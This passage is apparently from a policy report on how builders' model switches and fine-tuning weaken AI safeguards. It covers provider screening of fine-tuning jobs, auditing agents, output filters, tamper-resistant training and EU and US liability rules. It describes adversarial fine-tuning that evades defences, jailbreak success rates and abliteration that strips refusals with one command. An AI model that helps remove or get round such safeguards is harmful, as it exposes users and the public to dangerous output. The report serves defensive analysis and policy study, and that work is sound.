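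Privacy and control are reasons to choose any open-weight model. A hospital may prefer to keep patients' messages on its own computers, and a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer later changes the terms for newer versions. Builders that want to fine-tune a model have fewer options now that OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Anysphere needed a model that it could train further and sell under its own name, which ordinary access to a closed model doesn't allow.

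Speed can matter too. Since slower replies shortened Chai's conversations, a companion app might pick a smaller, faster model even at the same price.

Some of these reasons are also commercial. A coding company that customises a model hopes to sell more subscriptions, and a faster companion app keeps more users talking. The evidence can't show how many builders knew that the new model had weaker safeguards and accepted this to save money. Many may have compared price and quality without checking refusals.

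### The product after a switch

A builder that chooses a model with weaker safeguards can make up for some of the difference by adding its own. In CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, a filter on R1-0528 would have had to stop about 91% of the harmful answers to match the American models. That would be hard, especially if attackers also tried to fool the filter.

The garden shop could prevent most harmful answers by limiting what reaches the model. Searching the manuals first let through an assumed 10 of every 100 harmful requests, and R1-0528 would give harmful answers to about 9 of those. The American model would do so for fewer than one, so the switch would still have made the shop's chatbot many times less safe. Before the switch, though, the chatbot would have been much safer than a companion app that sends every message straight to the model.

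There is little evidence on the safeguards that real builders add. SPLX, an AI security company, tested Moonshot's older Kimi K2 at three levels of protection, starting with no system prompt, and judged the unprotected model unfit for anything close to production. SPLX has a commercial interest in finding such faults, and few builders would launch a product with no system prompt. Still, because SPLX also tested the model with protections added, its approach is closer to testing a real application than one that only tests the model without them.

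None of these evaluations measured a finished product before and after its builder changed models. The tests of the Kumma bear come closest, but its maker appears to have changed the filters and rules along with the model. A proper test would send the same requests to the complete product with each model, first with everything else unchanged and then with the builder's new filters and instructions. Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere may already have run a similar test, since the House committees reviewed internal evaluation records during their investigation.

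## What model providers do to keep safeguards in place

A provider that offers a model through an API applies controls when a builder opens an account, when it fine-tunes the model, and every time it sends a message. The provider can also cut off the builder's access. Almost none of these controls apply to a builder that switches to downloaded weights, as Airbnb did with Qwen.

### Opening an account

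An ordinary API account takes a few minutes to open. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for one person's government ID before letting them use some of its most advanced models. An ID check makes it harder for a suspended customer to return under a new name, but the provider learns little from it about what the customer will build. FoloToy, which sells the teddy bear, is a real company and would presumably have passed. The check also applies only to direct customers, and Alilo, the maker of the toy bunny, was not a direct customer.

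The builder also accepts terms of use, which let the provider close the account if the builder breaks them. But the terms provide no way to detect violations, and an honest builder can break them without knowing. The garden shop might promise to prevent harmful output, then fine-tune its chatbot on customer emails and never find out that this made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Screening fine-tuning jobs

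In 2024 Stanford HAI warned that selling fine-tuning through an API brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one. Providers that sell fine-tuning try to reduce these risks by checking the training data beforehand and the tuned model afterwards.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training, software scans the builder's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the job fails and the builder learns which categories were flagged. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and scores its replies in the same categories. A model that gives harmful replies too often can't be deployed. Builders can't change these thresholds, even if they have customised the filters on their live traffic.

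OpenAI's test of the tuned model covers more categories. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13, including instructions for illegal acts, sexual content involving minors, and propaganda. OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category and blocks a model that misses any of them. It also tells builders to run their own tests to make sure the model suits their purpose.

Scanning the fine-tuning data should stop the openly harmful examples that did the most damage in Qi and colleagues' experiments. It can't catch ordinary business data that happens to weaken refusals, and customers who mean harm can sometimes make their data look harmless. Only the test of the finished model can detect accidental damage, and that test compares the model's failure rate with a fixed threshold, not with its rate before fine-tuning. Suppose a provider blocks any model that fails more than 5 of 100 test requests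 in a category. If fine-tuning raised a model's true failure rate about thirteenfold, from 0.3% to 4%, the model would still pass about four times in five.

The same threshold would also block some fairly safe models. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would, by chance, fail more than 5 of 100 requests about 8% of the time. If the provider ran 13 such tests independently, about two-thirds of these models would fail at least one. Longer tests would reduce both kinds of error, but they cost more.

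Randomness in a model's outputs adds to the problem. Fraser and colleagues ran the same safety test five times on the same models and found that scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A researcher could reach a different conclusion about the same model depending on which run they used.

Builders have complained that OpenAI's safety checks on fine-tuning are inconsistent or unexplained. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one builder reported that a model had failed the safety tests after training on data that had passed before with the same settings and seed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another builder complained that OpenAI had rejected training data that the builder said followed its policies, without explaining why. Some of these rejections may have been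 correct, but outsiders can't inspect the data to check. Still, a builder that loses weeks to an unexplained rejection has a good reason to try an open-weight model, which it can train without a provider's approval.

### Auditing agents

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a more flexible check, in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, audits a fine-tuning job before the tuned model is deployed. The auditor can read the training data, query the model before and after training, and adapt a standard set of harmful requests to test for whatever it suspects. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

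The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make 13 models. Eight came from attacks described in earlier research, all of which had evaded existing defences. The other five came from benign data: the similar Alpaca and HelpSteer collections, material about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools.

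| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a second auditor that reviewed ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

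With all its tools and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks, nearly three times as many as the standard requests alone. It caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. But more tools did not always help. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the full set caught only 6.2%, partly because an auditor with more ways to probe a benign model also finds more to object to. Having a second auditor review ten separate audits worked much better in this setting.

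The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look because they come from 100 audits of only five benign models. A rate of 1% is a single false alarm. Even if the 100 audits had covered unrelated models, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

Small differences in that rate matter because most customers are presumably honest. If a provider handled 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year and 100 of them were malicious, an auditor with the measured rates would flag 56 of those and 999 harmless ones, so only about one in nineteen flagged jobs would be malicious. The provider would have to pay people to review the flagged jobs or reject them all, turning away hundreds of legitimate customers. Egler and colleagues don't consider the auditor ready for production, since attackers would still often get past it and each audit needs to become cheaper.

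Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Alpaca weakened refusals in several of the experiments described earlier. Egler and colleagues count an alarm about these models as an error because the customer had no bad intent, but a provider trying to protect its safeguards from well-meaning builders would want that alarm. The provider could warn these builders and advise them on repairs, and ban only attackers.

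### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the service the researchers used to make those models. It announced the closure and stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, it stopped organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days from starting new training jobs. The remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A company that tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day would have about a week to use the result, unless it could arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some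 cases.

OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure. In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it told developers that its newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Some customers guessed at other reasons. One suggested in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* that OpenAI wanted to save money, and another in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* thought it was short of computing power.

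The closure removes one way to weaken an OpenAI model, but its effect on products depends on what builders do next. If the garden shop goes back to an ordinary model with a better system prompt, it keeps all of that model's safety training. If it fine-tunes a downloaded model instead, it can weaken the safety training and also loses the provider's screening, filters and monitoring.

According to Sawers, Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, argues that a few companies, such as Cursor's developer, are training models more than ever. Voss says everyone else has turned to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model. The companies that train most are also among the best able to do without a closed provider, as Cursor's developer did for its flagship model.

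Builders can still tune some closed models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's own Nova models. It also lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, but that entry is out of date. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Claude 3 Haiku stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 10 March 2026 and shut down on 10 September in the only region where customers could tune it. Sawers's statement in May that builders could still tune Claude through Amazon was therefore already wrong for new jobs.

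Amazon has meanwhile expanded what builders can do with its models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) announced reinforcement fine-tuning for Nova 2 Lite. The builder supplies a rule or a judge model to score the model's answers, and training favours high-scoring answers. AWS suggests using it for chatbot conversations, among other things. A companion app could reward replies that keep people talking, much as Chai did when it chose between candidate replies. A scan of the training prompts would not reveal this, so the provider would also have to examine the scoring rule or test the finished model in long conversations.

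### Filters and monitoring on live traffic

A filter on the model's replies can catch a harmful answer whatever caused it, including careless fine-tuning, a permissive persona or a very long conversation, so it is the provider's best protection against mistakes that earlier checks missed.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's filters against help with weapons of mass destruction. They attacked a Claude model with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, with and without the filters. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. For a provider with thin margins, the extra computing is a substantial expense for protection against only a narrow range of requests.

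Filters also lack context about how an application is used. For example, a provider's filter can't detect that a talking teddy bear will read a sentence about kitchen knives to a child unless the builder has provided that information.

Monitoring can pick up patterns that no single message reveals, such as an account that sends hundreds of similar requests about break-ins. OpenAI said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024)). These checks could catch a model that passed its first test by luck. But monitoring usually finds problems only after they occur, and business customers often want to limit how much of their data a provider's staff can read. Monitoring also didn't prevent the Kumma scandal, so either it missed the bear's conversations or nobody acted on them.

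### Fewer refusals for vetted customers

A criminal and the company that owns a web server may use the same words to ask for a working attack on it. A provider that knows nothing about the customer has to refuse both or help both. If it first establishes who is asking, it can help the company and refuse the criminal.

Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, customers who verify their identity face fewer restrictions on security work but must still follow the company's usage rules. OpenAI's notice retiring the model gpt-5.5-cyber-preview recommends replacing it with "The most capable cyber model available to you", which suggests that customers qualify for different levels of access. Anthropic vetted customers more strictly for Mythos Preview, giving it only to organisations it had selected.

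These programmes serve the same commercial demand as Abliteration and its competitors. A security company gets the help it is willing to pay for, and the provider keeps the customer. Unlike an uncensored model, a model used through a vetted account can have looser limits on hacking and still refuse to help with fraud or biological weapons. The provider can also monitor how the customer uses the extra access and withdraw it.

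Vetting won't stop an approved employee who turns to crime, or a thief who steals an approved account. It also works better for a security company that can vouch for its five testers than for the builder of a public chatbot, who can't vouch for everyone who uses it. If the provider relaxed the model's refusals for that builder, any stranger using the chatbot would get fewer refusals too.

The cost of checking applicants may exclude small customers. If each check took $200 of staff time, a provider would recover that in just over a day from a customer who brings in $5,000 a month in profit, but would need 20 months with a customer who brings in $10 a month. Unless the provider automates the checks or accepts a loss, independent researchers and very small firms may find it easier to subscribe to an uncensored model.

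### Making safeguards last in open-weight models

The controls on accounts, training jobs and live messages run on the provider's servers, so a provider that releases a model's weights has to do its safety work before release. Ordinary refusal training can be undone, as abliteration shows, so researchers have looked for protections that survive attempts to remove them.

One method is to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents that could help someone make biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with protections added after training, and the researchers found no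 loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

If someone removes such a model's refusals, it will respond to requests for help with a biological weapon but lack the knowledge to provide that help. It can still use dangerous information in its prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a search tool could supply it. A builder that connects the model to the web for an innocent reason might therefore undo part of the protection. The models tested were also small, and a much larger one may be better at inferring what its training data left out.

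Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing many harms that arise in commercial products. A companion app doesn't need rare knowledge to make a lonely user feel guilty for leaving, and a model that has learned to write polite business emails can write fraudulent ones. Removing knowledge of hacking would probably make a model worse at the programming that many customers pay for.

Another approach, tamper-resistant training, leaves the knowledge in place but is meant to make the safeguards hard to train away. During training, the developer simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) showed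 that small changes to the test, sometimes just a different random seed, could make such defences fail. People who download the model also have years to find attacks that the provider didn't think to test.

Builders choose open-weight models partly because they can adapt them, so the safeguards have to resist harmful training without obstructing ordinary uses like the garden shop's fine-tuning on two thousand customer exchanges. A provider whose model was hard to fine-tune would probably lose builders to a competitor whose model was easier to adapt.

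A provider can also assume that its safeguards will fail and measure how dangerous the model would then be. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that this version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that the company classed as high risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss.

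Testing of this kind can justify withholding a model, but it doesn't make a released one safer. It also focuses on catastrophic misuse, so a model could pass and still be unsuitable for use in a toy. The forecast may also become outdated as people find better training methods and connect the model to better tools.

Practice lags well behind this research, as the low cost of stripping GLM-5.3's refusals shows.

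### What strictness costs the provider

Builders are the provider's paying customers, so the provider loses revenue when it turns them away. Even blocking a single job can cost it money. Microsoft, for example, doesn't charge for a training run if the tuned model fails the safety evaluation, so it pays for the computing itself. False alarms also push customers toward competitors, and Anthropic's retreat on Fable 5's filters shows that complaints can change a provider's policy within weeks. Tsoy's economic model gives another reason to expect too little investment in safety, because the provider pays for the work but recovers only part of what its builders gain from it.

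Providers also have reasons to be strict. They have far more money and reputation to lose than most builders, and a scandal in one small product can become associated with the provider. They may be less strict with larger customers. Suppose a scandal would cost a provider $500,000. A builder that brings in $10,000 of profit a month is worth keeping unless the monthly chance of a scandal exceeds 2%. For the garden shop, which might bring in $225 a month, the limit is 0.045%. By this calculation, a provider would tolerate about 44 times as much risk from the larger customer. There is no public evidence that providers treat customers this way, but they publish little about whom they suspend and why.

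Suspending builders may also just move the harm elsewhere. Suppose an application answers 5 of every 100 harmful requests on the provider's API, and 20 after its builder moves to an unfiltered open-weight model. If the provider suspends many such builders, the total number of harmful answers falls only if fewer than a quarter of them move and the rest close down. The provider's record improves either way, because the remaining harm involves someone else's model.

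This calculation leaves out builders that improve their products after a suspension, as FoloToy did. A companion app whose customers pay for restricted content would lose those sales if it complied, so switching to a more permissive provider may cost less.

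## Who is legally responsible when a modified model causes harm

A provider can close a builder's account, but that doesn't help anyone the product has already hurt, and the builder may switch to another company's model. The law can apply to the builder whichever model it uses. But a rule discourages a builder from weakening safeguards only if it costs the builder more when its product becomes less safe, and most rules written specifically for AI don't do that.

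### When a builder becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is powerful enough to carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces these duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026.

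A builder that modifies a model may become the provider of the new version, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission (2025) took the view in its guidelines that this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the builder can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

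The threshold does not seem to have changed since then. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, but probably means 18 July 2025.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. For example, the garden-machinery shop might fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The shop's two thousand customer exchanges average 500 tokens each, and the training passes over them three times. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each token.

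| | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The shop's fine-tuning | 3 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The shop would have to do about 1.7 million times as much training to count as a provider. Yet Cao and colleagues found that modest fine-tuning badly weakened this same model's refusals.

The Commission chose the threshold because it expects that much extra training to change what a model can do. This makes the threshold a sensible test for whether a model is new, but a poor test for whether it has lost a safeguard. The underlying principle may allow a stricter reading, since removing the refusals from a very capable model could change its systemic risk however little computing that took. The FAQ weighs against this reading because it describes the one-third rule as the specific case in which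 modifiers become providers, and presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers. Neither document binds the courts, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes remaining doubt about whether some modified models are regulated at all.

Even a builder that crossed the threshold would face mostly paperwork. It would have to document its own changes and training data, and it would have safety duties only if the model posed systemic risk.

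### Changing what a system is for

The Act also regulates AI systems, meaning finished applications. The company that sells an application is legally the system's provider, even if another company trained the model. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a company that uses a general-purpose chat system, through an API, to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even though it made no technical change to the model. CERRE finds other cases much harder to classify. For example, it is unclear whether an employer takes on a provider's duties when its staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves.

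The trigger therefore doesn't depend on whether the builder lowered safety. A recruiting app is covered even if it keeps all of the model's refusals, and removing them all from a companion app doesn't by itself make the app high-risk.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also spell out what the original provider must give a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, including information about known failures and access for testing. A provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use, so one sentence in its terms of use may deprive a builder of the help it needs to test properly.

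### The ban on nudification apps

One new rule does depend on safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Supplying a system is illegal if its purpose is to produce such material, or if it can foreseeably and repeatedly do so "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble lists refusal training, content filters and abuse detection among the measures that could count as safeguards.

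A builder that sells an app based on an image model can therefore break the law just by removing those protections from the model, while a business that only uses someone else's poorly protected system for lawful purposes does not break it.

The original developer's position is less clear. The developer might argue that its model produced no such material until somebody modified it. But a court may have to decide whether abliteration, which now takes one command, is a "significant technical modification".

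*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the ban as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99 of the Act, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two, so an app with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. The ban is also narrow and doesn't cover a chatbot that helps with fraud or encourages self-harm in writing.

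### Strict liability for software

The EU's revised product-liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), reaches much further. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, now including software, and victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, which is one day earlier than the original. Older products stay under the previous rules unless they are later substantially modified, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

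Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as its manufacturer. Product-safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This test depends on the danger rather than the computing power used, so a small fine-tuning job could meet it.

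That test won't matter for many builders, because a company that develops a product or puts its own name on it already counts as the manufacturer. It is liable for a defective application even if the fault lies in a component that another company supplied. The component's manufacturer may be liable too, in which case the victim can claim full compensation from either company.

How much falls on the model's provider depends partly on how the builder got the model:

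| Source of the model | The builder's position | The position of the company that trained it |
|---|---|---|
| API, unmodified | Liable for a defective application | Also liable if the model itself was the defective part |
| Provider's fine-tuning service | Liable | Probably harder to escape, since it authorised the modification |
| Downloaded weights that the builder fine-tuned | Liable | Can argue that the defect arose after release |
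| Free uncensored model from a hobbyist | Liable | Can make the same argument; the hobbyist is exempt if not acting commercially |

The second and third rows depend on whether the modification is within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control over modifications that it authorises or consents to, and it can't escape liability by blaming a substantial modification within its control. A provider that sells fine-tuning, tests the result and hosts it seems to fit that description. It is much less obvious whether a licence that permits anyone to alter downloaded weights amounts to consent.

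A builder could not easily excuse accidental damage by pleading ignorance. A manufacturer avoids liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. But researchers have been publishing evidence since 2023 that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and because the standard is objective, that evidence counts even if the shop's programmer never heard of it. Courts can also order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses.

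This comes closer than anything in the AI Act to making builders liable for lost safety, but it has large gaps. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. If a companion app makes a user feel guilty for leaving, the user has no claim unless medically recognised harm follows. The directive also does not cover money lost through bad advice, such as a travel chatbot's mistake about cancelling a booking. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent, and that the directive's strict liability does not extend to lost money.

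A company could also argue that a chatbot's harmful answer was information, which is not a product according to the directive's preamble. A victim would reply that the defect lay in the software that produced the answer. This dispute matters a great deal for text-based applications, and it will stay unsettled until courts have ruled on some cases.

### American laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes their thresholds as materially identical. The laws define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.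 Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that California's law covers between five and eight companies.

The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* counts the computing used in both the original training and any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model. Read literally, this might mean that a small company that fine-tuned a model already above the computing threshold for a frontier model had made a frontier model of its own. That reading seems strained, since the company would have contributed almost none of the computing. Even if it applied, a company without $500 million in revenue would escape most of the duties.

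Airbnb and DoorDash earn far more than that, so revenue would not exempt them. They are probably exempt because of the computing threshold, or because of the view that the developer is whoever did the original training.

The laws also concern a different scale of harm. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the Act requires planning and reporting but does not make developers liable for downstream harm. These laws would hardly affect a company that strips the refusals from an open-weight model and sells access to it for $10 a month.

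### American rules that reach applications

Laws on companion chatbots apply to the product's operator, regardless of the operator's size or who trained the model. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against certain sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. An injured user can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

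A company that removed the safeguards from its companion app's model without replacing them could be held liable under either law. SB 243 does not cover the garden shop's bot because the law excludes customer-service bots.

Another California law, AB 316, applies to any kind of application. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new duty, so the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

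Consumer-protection law applies to small companies too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" built partly on OpenAI's technology and advertised it as able to do something the company had never shown it could do. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Deception law therefore works best against builders that promise safety they don't deliver. A case against FoloToy would have been harder because its website didn't claim robust guardrails, so the FTC would have had to argue that selling the bear was unfair.

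There appear to be few lawsuits over a builder's use of another company's model. The clearest example involves My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat using OpenAI's technology. In January 2025 the FTC referred to the Justice Department a complaint about the chatbot's risks to young users, and in June Utah sued Snap, partly over the same chatbot. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites and described in the complaint how people had adapted open-source image models to create fake nude images. These cases involve a large company and sites that sold an openly abusive service, rather than a small business that damaged its model by accident.

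Better-known cases concern companies that trained their own models. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of the Character.AI app to proceed, including against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The same reasoning could apply to a builder and its provider, but the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) presents *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of responsibility along the supply chain, but the defendant in that case is also a provider.

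### Contracts and companies with little to lose

Providers and builders can rearrange these risks by contract, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. Under the business terms OpenAI published in November 2023, customers had to cover claims by outsiders arising from their applications. OpenAI capped its own liability to a customer at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. For the garden shop, with its $450 monthly bill, such a cap would be $5,400.

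OpenAI also promised to cover customers against copyright claims over its models' output, unless they had disabled its filtering or safety features. This exception penalises builders for switching off a safeguard, but only when the claim is about copyright.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that contracts of this kind allocate losses between the companies but not to the person harmed. The EU's directive forbids companies to limit their liability to victims by contract, though they can still divide the compensation among themselves afterwards. Under an exception for small software suppliers, a company that builds their software into its product can agree in advance not to seek repayment from them. A small seller of modified models could ask its customers to agree to this.

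A builder's indemnity protects a model provider only up to the amount the builder can pay. Suppose a court awards an injured user $500,000 against a builder with $30,000. If the provider is jointly liable, the user can collect the full sum from the provider, which can recover at most $30,000 under the indemnity. The provider loses at least $470,000, which is a good reason to check its customers more carefully. If the builder had downloaded the weights and the provider is not liable, the user bears that loss.

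The builder loses $30,000 either way, so none of these laws solves Shavell's problem of firms that can't pay. The directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but these help victims without making companies more careful. Small builders may also escape liability because nobody sues them. Lawyers paid a share of the damages have little reason to sue a company with no money, which may be one reason the known suits name large companies.

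Rules that don't depend on a builder's assets could have more effect. The directive allows an injured person to claim against the European importer of a product made elsewhere, so importers might ask a toymaker like FoloToy, based in Singapore, for test results before they take its bears. A regulator can also end a builder's business by ordering its app off the market, even if the builder has little money.

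### Where the duties should fall

One argument for putting the duties on providers is that they are few, have money and expert staff, and can protect every application built on a model at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that safeguards at the level of the model prevent prohibited content more reliably than overlapping safeguards from every downstream developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* expects that providers will need some duty to limit the risks from later modifications, such as by restricting what builders can change, but concedes that providers might become too restrictive in response. A provider of open weights could comply only by making its model hard to alter, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, or by not releasing it.

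The case for holding builders responsible is that they control how the model is modified and used. They choose the training data, the system prompt and the customers, and only they know that their users are, for example, four years old. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes assigning liability for each layer of a system to whoever controls that layer. A provider would then not be liable for harm that resulted from a customer deliberately removing the model's refusals. But builders are numerous and varied, and many lack the access or information to find out what their changes did. A demanding rule could drive small companies out of the market and still leave the rest unable to follow it.

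*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues against placing all the liability on any one party, because that party would answer for things outside its knowledge and control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an economic reason for sharing liability, which is that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a party that faces no liability will invest too little in doing so. Laufer and colleagues' game also supports sharing liability, since a weak rule for builders alone led the provider to do less on safety.

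European politicians are debating who should be liable for harm caused by AI after the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that centrist parties disagree about reviving such rules, and quotes a Green MEP who objects to special treatment for AI: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

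Sharing the duties is the most convincing position, but the right shares depend on how the builder gets its model. A provider that hosts the fine-tuned model can test it before and after training far more cheaply than the garden shop can, so it makes sense to hold the provider responsible for that testing. Once a builder has downloaded the weights, only the builder, or the company that hosts the modified model for it, can run the tests. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests holding targeted duties in reserve, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities, for builders that can raise risk to an unacceptable level. Requiring builders to repeat a basic refusal test after fine-tuning would modestly extend that idea, and it would cover builders that don't know their model has changed.
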